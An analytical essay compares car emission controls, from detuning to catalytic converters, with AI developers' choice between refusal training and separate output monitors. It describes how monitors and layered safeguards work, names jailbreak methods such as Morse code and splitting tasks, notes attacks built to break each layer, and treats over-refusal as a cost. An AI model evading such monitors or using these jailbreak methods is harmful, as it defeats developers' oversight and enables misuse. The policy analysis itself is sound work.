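# From engine detuning to exhaust treatment: do costly restrictions on AI models push developers toward output-side monitors?

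## The claim and the terms it uses

In 1970 the United States Congress passed a Clean Air Act that set far stricter limits on car exhaust than those then in force. Carmakers at first cut emissions mainly by delaying the spark that ignites the fuel, changing the mixture of air and fuel and, from the 1973 model year, feeding some exhaust gas back into the cylinders. Detuning, which means adjusting an engine away from its most efficient settings so that it emits less, increased fuel use and reduced performance. From the 1975 model year most new cars had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Engineers call this after-treatment because it cleans exhaust that has already left the engine. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes how the converter let manufacturers tune engines for efficient combustion again while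 still meeting the limits. *Fuel Economy of the 1975 Models* (Austin and Hellman, 1974) attributes most of the 1975 models' gain in fuel economy to changes in emission controls and engine tuning.

Developers of artificial intelligence face a problem of similar shape. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help with harmful work as well as useful work. Its developer can build restrictions into the model, or can run a separate system that checks what users send and what the model returns. If the parallel with cars holds, the built-in restrictions are AI's version of detuning, the separate system is its converter, and developers will come to rely on the separate system for the same reason carmakers did. The claim has four steps:

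1. A limit binds, meaning that the maker would exceed it by doing nothing.
2. The first way of meeting the limit makes the product worse.
3. A separate device meets the limit more cheaply.
4. The maker loosens the original restriction, because the device now does its work.

The first three steps can be true even if the fourth is false. For example, a carmaker could have added a catalytic converter without changing the spark timing.

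Congress wrote the limit for cars, but AI developers have often written their own. For example, the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was applying in May 2025 required it to add stronger protections once a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability, or if it had not yet established that the model fell well short of them. Such a limit can be as binding as a law for as long as the company keeps to it. The third step also needs care, since "more cheaply" is meaningful only at an equal level of harm, and a device that costs little but stops little does not meet the limit.

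### Changing the model and checking its exchanges

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It has many layers of simple computing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes so that its predictions improve.

This happens in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained in how to answer questions or when to decline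 them. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human ratings. Finally, they combine the model with other software to make a product. The report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

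Developers can restrict a model at several of these points. Before pre-training, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. During post-training, the developer can train the model to decline certain requests (refusal training). It can also further train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge the model has already learned (unlearning). All three are internal restrictions, meaning that the limit is part of the model and is copied along with its weights.

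An output-side monitor is a part of the system around the model that checks exchanges between user and model and can block a response or redirect the request. Its main component is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories, in this case allowed and blocked. The name "output-side" fits the comparison with exhaust but is slightly too narrow, since many monitors also read the user's request, and some inspect the model's internal activity while it works. These still count as monitors because they don't change the main model's weights.

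The notation of Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, makes the difference exact. A model B with weights θ turns a request x into an answer ŷ:

B(x | θ) = ŷ

Safety training replaces θ with a new set of weights, θ_safe. Every later answer then comes from the altered weights, whether the question concerns explosives or cookery. A separate monitor S has weights φ of its own, and gives a verdict ŝ, safe or unsafe, on the request and the answer together:

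S(x, y | φ) = ŝ

Here θ stays as it was. An answer that passes the check is the answer the model would have given anyway, and the developer can revise φ quickly, say after discovering a new kind of attack, without retraining the model. Running a second model alongside the first takes extra computing and adds some delay. Safety training adds neither when the model is in use, but it can make the model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, a loss known as the alignment tax.

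Both approaches make mistakes, which look much alike to the user. Over-refusal occurs when the model itself declines a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a stuck process. A false positive occurs when a monitor flags a harmless exchange as harmful. Reducing over-refusal requires more training, while a developer can often reduce false positives by moving the threshold at which the monitor acts. Developers may also choose to accept more false positives by giving a monitor a safety margin, so that it deliberately blocks some content that is probably harmless and misses less of the harmful content. Anthropic tuned its monitors this cautiously when it launched the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It softened the effect with a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

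Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack. A student or a health official could have a good reason to ask, but an attacker could ask the same question in the same words. Users can add to the difficulty by deliberately evading a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them, such as writing the request in Morse code or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

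An early version of the AI claim started from the problem of jailbreaks. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 post, the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse of a model it serves to customers even if the model's refusals remained easy to break. The company could do this with identity checks, automated monitoring, human review of suspicious exchanges, and bans. Refusal training was a useful addition to the plan, but little depended on it.

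Relying on output-side monitors works only where the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately without a monitor or with the monitor deleted. The claim about monitors barely applies to those models, so internal restrictions matter more for them.

### Displacement, layering and enabled release

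Displacement, the fourth step of the chain applied to AI, occurs when a developer loosens an internal restriction because a monitor now does the same job, while the level of harm the developer tolerates doesn't change. A developer that relaxes its refusal training because it has decided to accept more harm has changed its policy, so this doesn't count as displacement.

Developers often add a monitor without loosening anything else. This is layering, which is easy to mistake for displacement. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that every known safeguard has weaknesses, so developers use several in the hope that one will stop what another lets through. It calls this defence-in-depth.

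Some invented figures show how the same monitor can lead to either result. Suppose refusal training gets a model to decline 98 of every 100 harmful requests, and the developer is prepared to live with the two answers that get out. It then adds a monitor that stops nine harmful answers in ten. On average only 0.2 answers per 100 requests now reach a user. If the developer leaves matters there, it has layered its safeguards and cut the harm to a tenth. But it could also use up the gain. It could retrain the model to decline only 80 harmful requests in 100, so as to be rid of a good deal of over-refusal. Twenty harmful answers would then leave the model, the monitor would stop 18, and two would reach users, as before. That would be displacement. In general, if the model declines a share r of harmful requests and the monitor stops a share m of the harmful answers that remain, the share that gets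 through is

(1 − r)(1 − m)

so a rise in m leaves room for a fall in r. The sum assumes that m holds steady when r changes, and this may be too generous. The requests that a looser model newly answers might be just the ones the monitor finds hard to judge. Nor need the two safeguards fail independently: Bengio and colleagues note that a sophisticated attacker can design an attack to break each layer in turn.

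Enabled release is harder to tell apart from layering. Suppose a more capable model's harmful answers could do far more damage, so the developer will accept only 0.2 of them per 100 requests. With refusal training alone, the model gives two per 100, ten times too many, and the developer keeps it off the market. With the monitor, it meets the limit and goes on sale. The monitor has made it possible to sell a model that the developer would otherwise withhold, without loosening any restrictions inside the model. The safeguards are identical to those in the layering example, and the only difference is what the developer would have done without the monitor.

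Two months before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic limited a model of the same class to selected organisations that defend software. It said it hoped to offer such capabilities to all users once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It explained the general release of Claude Fable 5 by saying that it now judged its safeguards strong enough.

Developers adopt monitors for a different reason in each outcome. In displacement, they do so because the internal restriction is costly. In layering, they need only distrust any single safeguard, and in enabled release, the model is too dangerous to sell without a monitor. A count of how many companies now run monitors would therefore be weak evidence on whether costly restrictions push developers towards them.

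### What evidence would separate them

An inspector could look under a car's bonnet to see which emissions controls it had. When General Motors fitted an improved converter to some California cars for the 1978 model year, it removed the exhaust recirculation and spark-delay devices, and Dexter could report that they were gone. Ford seems to have planned layering instead, keeping exhaust recirculation alongside the new converter on its larger 1979 cars. A language model's refusal training is spread through the weights, not contained in a removable part, so an outsider has to infer how strict that training is from how the model behaves.

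The most telling test is to give successive models the same mix of harmful and harmless requests with their monitors switched off. If later models decline fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones, the developer has reduced over-refusal by making refusal training more accurate, not by relying on the monitor. If they also decline fewer harmful requests, the internal restriction has loosened. This counts as displacement only if the monitor was the reason for the change and no more harm reaches users when it is switched on. The developer's stated reason for retraining the model, and the timing, would help establish whether the monitor was the reason. For restrictions on knowledge, the equivalent sign is that a later model, tested without its monitor, has dangerous knowledge its predecessor lacked, after the developer has restored text it used to filter out. General progress in capability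 could produce a similar result, so the record of what was in the training text matters as much as the test score.

If developers are layering, the same tests would show refusals staying equally strict, or growing stricter, after the monitor is introduced. One such result soon after the introduction is weak evidence, because a developer needs time to trust a new safeguard before relaxing an old one. It would be much stronger evidence if refusals didn't loosen over several generations of models.

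The evidence for enabled release is mostly in the developer's conduct. The developer would have held a model back, stated a condition for selling it, and sold it once a monitor met that condition. Supplying the same model to vetted customers with the monitor off would be further evidence, since it would mean the decisive restriction was outside the weights. But companies also delay products for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity, and outsiders cannot observe what a company would have done without its monitor. Enabled release and displacement can also happen together, as when a developer releases a model because it has a monitor, but the model refuses less than earlier models when that monitor is off.

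## How engines were detuned, and what it cost

Between the 1968 and 1973 model years, US federal limits took effect for three pollutants in car exhaust: carbon monoxide, unburnt hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Each forms differently in the engine, so an adjustment that reduced one could leave another unchanged or increase it.

Carbon monoxide is a colourless, poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns with too little air. Hydrocarbons are the compounds that make up petrol, and some pass through the engine unburnt, for example where the flame goes out against a cool cylinder wall. General Motors (1970) said in a newspaper advertisement about its pollution research that 60% of the unburnt hydrocarbons from a car without emission controls came from the exhaust. The rest escaped from the crankcase, the fuel tank and the carburettor (the device that mixes fuel with air), and carmakers dealt with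 those leaks separately. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine.

Plenty of air and a high temperature help fuel burn completely, which leaves little carbon monoxide or hydrocarbon, but high temperatures also produce nitrogen oxides. Petrol evaporates poorly in a cold engine, so the engine needs a mixture rich in fuel, and much of the excess leaves unburnt or as carbon monoxide. Nitrogen oxides tend to be lower while the engine is cold, according to the National Academies' *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines Passing Emission Certification for 1975 and 1976*, part of a study that the 1970 Clean Air Act called for.

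### The limits

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards for Newly Manufactured Gasoline- and Diesel-Powered Light-Duty* lists the limits by model year, along with the Clean Air Act's original targets. Regulators set the 1968 and 1969 limits as concentrations in the exhaust, but Dexter gives figures in grams per mile.

| Model years | Hydrocarbons (g/mile) | Carbon monoxide (g/mile) | Nitrogen oxides (g/mile) |
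|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls (estimate) | 11 | 80 | 4 |
| 1968–69 | 3.3 | 33 | no limit |
| 1970–71 | 2.2 | 23 | no limit |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 39 | no limit |
| 1973–74 | 3.4 | 39 | 3.0 |
| Clean Air Act targets | 0.41 (from 1975) | 3.4 (from 1975) | 0.4 (from 1976) |

The limits became stricter in 1972. They appear looser because regulators switched that year to a more demanding test, which produced higher readings for the same car.

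In the 1970 Act, the U.S. Congress required hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to fall by at least 90% from the levels allowed by the 1970 limits. Nitrogen oxides had no limit in 1970, so the Act required a 90% cut from the average measured on 1971 cars. Regulators tested 245 of those cars to find that average (Huls, 1973, *Evolution of Federal Light-Duty Mass Emission Regulations*). Dexter gives the 1970 limits, evidently restated for a later test, as 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons and 34 grams of carbon monoxide. The 1975 targets are a tenth of each.

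These cuts came on top of earlier ones. Ed Cole, the president of General Motors, complained about this in a letter to Senator Edmund Muskie, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). Cole wrote that the bill would require reductions of 98% in hydrocarbons and 97.5% in carbon monoxide compared with cars of 1960, and that General Motors did not know how to achieve them in mass production. Regulators and Congress later postponed the targets. The 1975 limits were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide. The original target for hydrocarbons took effect in 1980, the one for carbon monoxide in 1981, and the 0.4-gram target for nitrogen oxides in 1994.

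Carmakers therefore relied on detuning mainly to meet the looser limits of 1968 to 1974. By the end of that period, it had cut emissions considerably. The White House (1975) estimated that cars from the 1973 and 1974 model years emitted about 65% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than cars built before 1968.

### Spark, mixture and recirculated exhaust

Carmakers chose this approach when an alternative was already available. In June 1964 California certified four exhaust-control devices as practical and reasonably priced, and three of them were catalytic converters from outside suppliers. Two months later the carmakers announced they would provide their own systems for 1966 models sold in the state. Chrysler delayed the spark and made the mixture leaner, with more air per unit of fuel. General Motors, Ford and American Motors did much the same and added an air pump. Dexter reports that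 Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices, while the others cost the same. These were purchase prices, so they excluded any extra fuel drivers had to buy.

A spark plug normally fires slightly before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, because the mixture takes time to burn. With the best timing, pressure peaks just after the piston starts back down, and the expanding gas does the most work. If the spark comes later, more of the fuel burns while the piston is already moving away, so the peak temperature is lower and less nitrogen oxide forms. The exhaust also leaves the cylinder hotter, so leftover hydrocarbons can keep burning as they flow out. But the energy in that extra heat no longer pushes the piston, so the engine loses power and uses more fuel for the same work. According to *The 1970 General Motors Emission Control Systems* (1970), General Motors extended its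 use of delayed spark that year with a control linked to the transmission.

The change to leaner mixtures explains some of the complaints about how cars drove, but it is a poor explanation for the fuel they wasted. Petrol and air are in chemical balance at roughly 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel by weight. A leaner mixture reduces carbon monoxide and, up to a point, hydrocarbons, because more of the fuel has oxygen to burn with. It can also save fuel, which is partly why Chrysler later developed an engine to run at 18 to one. But a lean mixture burns slowly and gives less power. If it's too lean, the engine hesitates or misfires, and misfires send unburnt fuel into the exhaust. Slightly lean mixtures also tend to produce more nitrogen oxides.

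The air pump blew fresh air into the exhaust just outside the cylinders, which helped carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons finish burning. This was a simple form of after-treatment, so carmakers were combining it with detuning almost a decade before they fitted converters.

The 1973 limit on nitrogen oxides brought exhaust gas recirculation to most new cars. The returned exhaust dilutes the fresh mixture. It has already burned, so it absorbs heat without releasing any and lowers the peak temperature. Without recirculation, engines emitted about three to eight grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The National Academies committee found that prototypes for 1975 recirculated about 10% of the exhaust to stay below three grams.

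Diluting the mixture also reduces power and slows the flame. To keep the engine running smoothly, carmakers had to enrich the mixture, which used more fuel and increased hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Most systems shut off the recirculation at idle and at full throttle. These effects worsened quickly as more exhaust was recirculated. The committee warned that recirculating 20% or more would greatly reduce fuel economy and make cars drive badly enough to be a safety hazard, and that they still would not come close to 0.4 grams.

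The committee also estimated the lowest emissions a standard-size car could achieve without a catalyst. A lean setting would give about 1 gram of hydrocarbons, 10 of carbon monoxide and 2.5 of nitrogen oxides per mile. A rich setting, with air pumped into the exhaust, would reduce nitrogen oxides to 1.5 grams but raise hydrocarbons to 1.5 and carbon monoxide to 25. Both estimates assumed exhaust recirculation and an improved carburettor. They are based on the 1972 test, which gave somewhat higher readings than the 1975 one, but every figure is more than double the Act's target. The committee concluded that further cuts in emissions from conventional engines would have to come from treating the exhaust.

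### What lower compression costs in theory

An engine's compression ratio is the largest volume of the space above the piston divided by the smallest. With a higher ratio, the hot gas expands further after it burns and transfers more of its energy to the piston. In the 1971 model year, General Motors lowered the ratio across its range. This had little direct effect on pollution. Operation CHARM's *Lower Compression Ratios*, an extract from a later workshop manual, says that such a change reduces hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides slightly.

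The effect on efficiency is easier to calculate. For an ideal petrol engine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work is

efficiency = 1 − r^(1−γ)

where r is the compression ratio and γ (gamma) is a property of the gas: its heat capacity at constant pressure divided by its heat capacity at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, so a cut in compression from 10 to 8.5 gives:

- r = 10: 1 − 10^(−0.4) = 1 − 0.398 = 0.602
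- r = 8.5: 1 − 8.5^(−0.4) = 1 − 0.425 = 0.575

Efficiency falls from 60.2% to 57.5%. The engine gets 4.4% less work from each gallon, or needs 4.6% more fuel to do the same work.

No car engine of the period came near 60% efficiency. The formula assumes that the fuel burns instantly with the piston at the top, that no heat escapes through the cylinder walls, and that nothing is lost to friction. It also ignores the effort of drawing air past a partly closed throttle, which takes up much of an engine's work in town driving. Some of these omissions make the formula overstate the efficiency lost to lower compression, since a high-compression engine also loses more to heat and friction. Others make it understate the loss. Hot burning gas has a lower γ than cool air, and if γ is 1.3 the efficiencies become 49.9% and 47.4%, a relative loss of 5%. If a carmaker fits a larger engine to recover the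 lost power, the car will use still more fuel.

The Chevrolet Camaro illustrates how uncertain the real loss of power was. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Getting the Lead Out*, Chevrolet reduced the compression ratio of the car's most powerful small V8 from 11 to 9 for 1971. The formula predicts a loss of about 5%, or some 19 horsepower on an engine rated at 360. Chevrolet admitted to a loss of about 15, on a different rating basis. *Car and Driver* estimated more than 40, after its 1971 car finished a quarter-mile run going almost 7 mph slower than its 1970 car had, despite being nearly 100 pounds lighter. But the magazine had prepared its 1970 car well, so some of the difference may have come from the individual cars rather than the lower compression.

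### The fall in fuel economy

*The Effect of Emission Standards and Gasoline Quality on Fuel Consumption* (Cantwell, Kinnear and Russell, 1975) measured the fuel economy of six 1970 cars, 22 from 1974 and 22 from 1975 on the government's city and highway tests, then combined the results with published data. It found that average fuel economy fell by 14% between 1967 and 1974, then recovered about half of the loss in 1975. A 14% drop in miles per gallon means burning about 16% more fuel over the same distance.

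The study's sample contained no cars from 1967, so the baseline came from other people's tests. With only six cars from 1970, the estimate also depends heavily on how well the published data compared similar cars. A newer car might use more fuel because of its emission controls, or because it is heavier or has a larger engine.

In *Fuel Economy Trends in Passenger Car Fleets*, Gray, Freeman and colleagues (1979) analysed records for 20,728 cars from the 1967 to 1977 model years. The records included each car's weight, engine size, compression ratio, carburettor arrangement, transmission, axle ratio, monthly mileage and whether it had air conditioning. They used linear regression to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to fuel economy when the others stayed the same. Fuel economy was appreciably lower around 1973 than in 1967, and rose in the 1975 to 1977 models.

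If carmakers lowered compression because of emission rules, then the regression, by holding compression constant, leaves out part of the loss in fuel economy it is meant to measure. Another comparison in the same study avoids some of this problem. Cars that met California's stricter limits had lower fuel economy than cars that met the federal ones. Both versions were on sale at the same time, so general changes in car design over the years can't explain the gap, which is good evidence that the limits themselves reduced fuel economy.

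### How much was weight?

Weight greatly affected fuel use. *Environmental Law Reporter's The Gas Hog An Endangered Species (1973)* cites government figures showing that a 4,500-pound car cost twice as much to fuel as a 2,500-pound one. At that rate, adding 200 pounds to a 4,000-pound car would increase its fuel use by about 6%. This probably exaggerates the effect of weight alone, because heavy cars also tended to have large engines.

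Some of the added weight came from safety equipment. The Camaro gained almost 200 pounds in its 1970 redesign, partly from protective beams in the doors, and more in 1973 from bumpers that had to withstand a 5 mph impact. A simple comparison of old and new cars would attribute the effects of all this weight to emission controls.

LaPointe (1973), in *Factors Affecting Vehicle Fuel Economy*, found that the typical 1973 car had 22% lower fuel economy than its 1967 equivalent on a city and suburban route that Ford used for testing. He attributed 60% of the decline to emission controls and the rest to heavier cars with larger engines. Emission controls therefore accounted for about 13 percentage points of the decline, close to the 14% that Cantwell and colleagues found two years later by a different method. Huebner and Gasser (1973), in *Energy and the Automobile*, also attributed substantial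 losses since 1968 to both weight and emission controls.

The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive. LaPointe's figure comes from a single route, and Ford was asking Congress to freeze the limits in 1973, which gave it a reason to emphasise their drawbacks. Buyers were also moving to small cars, so the average car on the road lost less than 22%, and the average for all new cars understates the loss for any particular kind of car.

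Testing the same car twice removes the problem of weight. *An Investigation of Fuel Economy Potential of Six 1976 Model Vehicles* (Fleming and Campbell, 1977) tested 18 cars, three of each model. Each car ran first as the manufacturer had set it up, then with the emission controls disabled and the spark and mixture adjusted for the best fuel economy that still allowed the car to drive acceptably. Combined city and highway fuel economy improved by 4.3% to 14.1%, with an average of 8.6%. An earlier test at the same federal research centre, *Investigation of the fuel economy potential of three late-model automobiles*, found gains of 11% to 40%, depending on the control system and the type of driving.

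The results show that engine settings chosen to meet emission limits increase fuel use even when weight stays the same. They can't be used to work out how much fuel the 1974 models wasted, because these cars date from after converters arrived. They also leave out any loss from lower compression, because the researchers adjusted only the settings and controls.

### Why carmakers lowered compression

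Compressing the fuel-air mixture heats it, and if it gets too hot it can ignite at the wrong moment. This is called knock, and it can damage the engine. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock, and refiners had long added lead to raise it. An engine with lower compression can run on lower-octane fuel, which refiners could supply without lead.

Lead ruins catalytic converters, and this was the main reason the carmakers gave for the change. Cole announced in January 1970 that General Motors could lower the compression of all its engines from the 1971 model year, so that they could run on unleaded petrol. The company explained in an April advertisement that such fuel could make long-lasting converters technically feasible. Ford and General Motors both planned to design all or nearly all their new cars for 91-octane unleaded petrol (Wagner, 1971, *Motor Gasoline and Automotive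 Air Pollution*). Carmakers also told the press that they could not meet the 1975 limits if drivers kept using leaded fuel (*Cleaner Air Unleaded petrol in America*, a newspaper report from the time).

They had other reasons too. The health secretary, Robert Finch, had proposed in 1969 that oil companies begin phasing out lead, and Cole told Muskie that cutting the particles in exhaust would depend on unleaded fuel. Leaded petrol also clogged the valves and pipes of exhaust recirculation systems. Lower compression reduced pollution slightly by itself, but probably not by enough to justify redesigning every engine in the range. Most of the 1971 cut is better explained as preparation for devices that General Motors did not fit across its range until 1975.

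For four model years, buyers of these cars got lower compression without a converter. If a typical engine's compression ratio fell from 10 to 8.5, the formula's 4.4% loss would be about a third of the 13% or 14% that LaPointe and Cantwell et al. measured. LaPointe lists no other cause that could account for the 4.4%, so his figure for emission controls presumably includes it. Attributing the whole loss to detuning therefore overstates detuning's effect, since some of the loss came from preparing cars for after-treatment.

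A converter also could not undo this loss by allowing an earlier spark or less recirculated exhaust. To raise compression again, carmakers would have needed unleaded petrol with a higher octane number. Cantwell and colleagues calculated that 96 octane would be the best choice, reducing crude oil use by 2% compared with the 91-octane unleaded fuel then on sale. Refiners would have had to invest up to $20 billion to make it.

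## How catalytic converters recovered part of the loss

General Motors had lowered its compression ratios to prepare for catalytic converters, which reached buyers in the autumn of 1974, on the 1975 models. Each converter held ceramic pellets or a ceramic honeycomb coated with a thin layer of platinum, often mixed with palladium. The exhaust flowed over this coating.

Platinum is a catalyst, meaning that it speeds up a chemical reaction and remains unchanged afterwards. Carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons will burn if they stay hot enough and have enough oxygen, but exhaust usually cools too quickly. On a platinum surface they react at a much lower temperature:

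1. Oxygen molecules in the exhaust stick to the metal and split into single atoms.
2. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons combine with those atoms.
3. The products, carbon dioxide and water vapour, leave the surface and make room for more exhaust.

For carbon monoxide, and for octane as an example of a hydrocarbon, the overall reactions are

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

2C₈H₁₈ + 25O₂ → 16CO₂ + 18H₂O

Engineers call this device an oxidation catalyst because both reactions add oxygen. It needs spare oxygen in the exhaust, either from a lean mixture or from an air pump. It has almost no effect on nitrogen oxides, which become harmless by losing oxygen. Carmakers therefore still controlled nitrogen oxides inside the engine, by recirculating exhaust and delaying the spark.

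William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimated that even a mediocre catalyst would destroy 80% of the carbon monoxide and about half of the hydrocarbons. His ruling on the 1975 limits, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), also dealt with fears that the devices would break. Some catalysts that had melted during tests still oxidised more than 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. If a catalyst stopped working altogether, the car would drive as before, so the driver would be safe but might not notice the failure.

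### Unleaded petrol and a warm exhaust

Lead from petrol settles on the converter's platinum and keeps the exhaust from reaching it. The car industry's researchers knew this by 1957, but Dexter reports that they thought it more practical to develop a lead-resistant catalyst than to remove lead from petrol. Regulators eventually removed the lead. In January 1973 the EPA published rules to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon available across the country by July 1974. It expected the average to be about 0.03 grams, because unleaded petrol picks up traces of lead on its way to the filling station.

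Even traces of lead in gasoline could raise a car's emissions. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a lawsuit over the 1975 deadline, Judge Leventhal (1973) reviewed the EPA's figures for one Chrysler car. The EPA estimated that raising the gasoline's lead content from 0.03 to 0.05 grams increased the car's hydrocarbon emissions after 4,000 miles from 0.27 to 0.29 grams per mile, and its carbon monoxide emissions from 1.51 to 1.66.

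The switch to unleaded petrol used extra oil that a car's fuel economy figures leave out. Ruckelshaus accepted an estimate that refiners would need 2% more petroleum to reach the required octane without lead. Cantwell and colleagues calculated that using leaded petrol instead would save 6% to 10% of the crude oil, though their figure included the efficiency of engines as well as refineries. On either estimate, miles per gallon overstates how much oil the converter saved. Estimates of the cost in money varied even more. Chrysler expected unleaded petrol to cost drivers four cents a gallon more, while a consultants' study put the extra production cost at less than a quarter of a cent.

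A converter also works poorly until the exhaust has heated it to a few hundred degrees Celsius. During this time, a petrol engine needs a rich mixture and produces the most carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Carmakers responded by heating the incoming mixture and fitting chokes that stopped enriching it soon after the engine started. The National Academy of Sciences told Congress that engines with these changes tended to stall and hesitate, according to evidence that Leventhal quoted. So for the first minutes of a journey, carmakers still depended on engine adjustments that drivers noticed.

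### How much fuel economy returned

Cantwell and colleagues estimated that about half of the 14% loss was recovered in 1975. Austin and Hellman found a larger improvement using the EPA's emission tests. They calculated that the 1975 models would travel 13.8% further on a gallon than the 1974 models if buyers chose the same mix of cars, and attributed 11.5 percentage points of this to better emission controls and engine tuning.

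If the 1967 figure is 100, a 14% loss leaves the 1974 cars at 86. Recovering half of the loss brings the 1975 cars to 93, about 8% better than 1974. An 11.5% gain would bring them to 96, recovering about 70% of the loss. The choice of cars may explain some of the difference between the two results. Cantwell and colleagues relied on a small sample and published data, while the EPA's certification tests used cars that manufacturers had prepared before production began. Ruckelshaus noted that Ford's certification cars had a significantly different air-fuel mixture from the cars it sold.

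General Motors, which had about 40% of the market, improved its fuel economy by 28%. Simple averaging suggests that this accounted for about 11 of the 13.8 points, leaving the other manufacturers with an average gain of about 4%. Yet Ford fitted converters to 70% of its 1975 cars and Chrysler to 75%. Evidently, converters did not save much fuel unless the manufacturer also retuned its engines. General Motors had more to gain from retuning because its 1974 cars had the worst average fuel economy of any American manufacturer's.

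These savings came even as two of the three federal emissions limits tightened. Measured by the 1975 test, the limits fell from 3.0 to 1.5 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and from 28 to 15 for carbon monoxide, while the limit for nitrogen oxides stayed at 3.1. General Motors could loosen its engine settings and still meet the stricter limits because a separate device, the catalytic converter, now reduced emissions in their place, which is displacement in the sense used for AI models.

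Popular accounts sometimes go further and say that the converter ended the conflict between clean exhaust and fuel economy. Fleming and Campbell showed why this is wrong. The average gain of 8.6% that they got by removing the emission controls from 1976 cars and retuning them came on top of whatever the factory-fitted converters had already saved. The researchers then took one car of each of the six models, kept the fuel-saving settings and refitted the converter. The average emissions, in grams per mile, were:

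| Pollutant | Best fuel economy, no converter | Best fuel economy, with converter | 1976 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 2.09 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 6.23 | 2.74 | 15 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 6.57 | 6.63 | 3.1 |

With a converter, all six cars met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide at their most economical settings, but none met the limit for nitrogen oxides. Most of the fuel economy still missing in 1976 was therefore lost to controlling nitrogen oxides, which the converter could not remove. Fleming and Campbell thought that computerised spark timing and better control of recirculated exhaust might reduce this loss, but they tested only conventional equipment.

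The recovery also depended on how strict the limits were. Before converters went on sale, the National Academy of Sciences (1973) warned Congress that they would bring a severe fuel penalty. It estimated that emission control, including fuel, would cost about $100 a year per car for a 1973 engine and $225 for a converter system that met the Clean Air Act's original 1975 targets. Those targets allowed about a quarter of the emissions permitted by the limits that applied in 1975. The fuel savings of 1975 therefore don't refute the Academy's forecast, which assumed much stricter limits. Cantwell and colleagues also expected stricter limits to bring significant new losses.

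### Removing nitrogen oxides as well

Nitrogen oxides can give up their oxygen to carbon monoxide, which turns both into harmless gases:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

Rhodium, a metal related to platinum, promotes this reaction well. A converter with both metals can treat carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides together, so engineers call it a three-way catalyst. Universal Oil Products, an American catalyst maker, proposed one for cars in 1973.

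The converter must add oxygen to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons while removing it from nitrogen oxides in the same exhaust. If the mixture is lean, the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with the plentiful free oxygen, but the nitrogen oxides don't break down. If the mixture is rich, the nitrogen oxides lose their oxygen, but there isn't enough to burn all the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. All three reactions work well only in a narrow window around the point of chemical balance, about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. An ordinary carburettor could not keep the mixture in that window as the driver sped up and slowed down.

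Engineers solved this by measuring the exhaust and continually correcting the mixture. An oxygen sensor ahead of the catalyst produces a voltage that changes sharply at the point of balance. When the voltage indicates spare oxygen, an electronic controller adds a little fuel, and when it indicates too little, the controller cuts the fuel back. The air-fuel ratio swings slightly to either side of 14.5 but stays close enough for the catalyst to work.

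Volvo, Saab, the German parts maker Bosch and the American catalyst maker Engelhard developed a system of this kind. California's air regulator published results from four Volvo test cars in June 1976. The averages, which Dexter reproduces, allowed for wear over 50,000 miles:

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo with sensor and three-way catalyst | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
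| Original Clean Air Act targets | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| California limits for 1977 | 0.41 | 9.0 | 1.50 |
| Federal limits for 1976 | 1.50 | 15.0 | 3.10 |

Volvo's California cars beat emissions targets that American carmakers had called impossible. They averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, better than the more polluting Volvos sold in the other 49 states. Dexter attributes the gain to removing exhaust recirculation and delayed spark, which the catalyst had made unnecessary.

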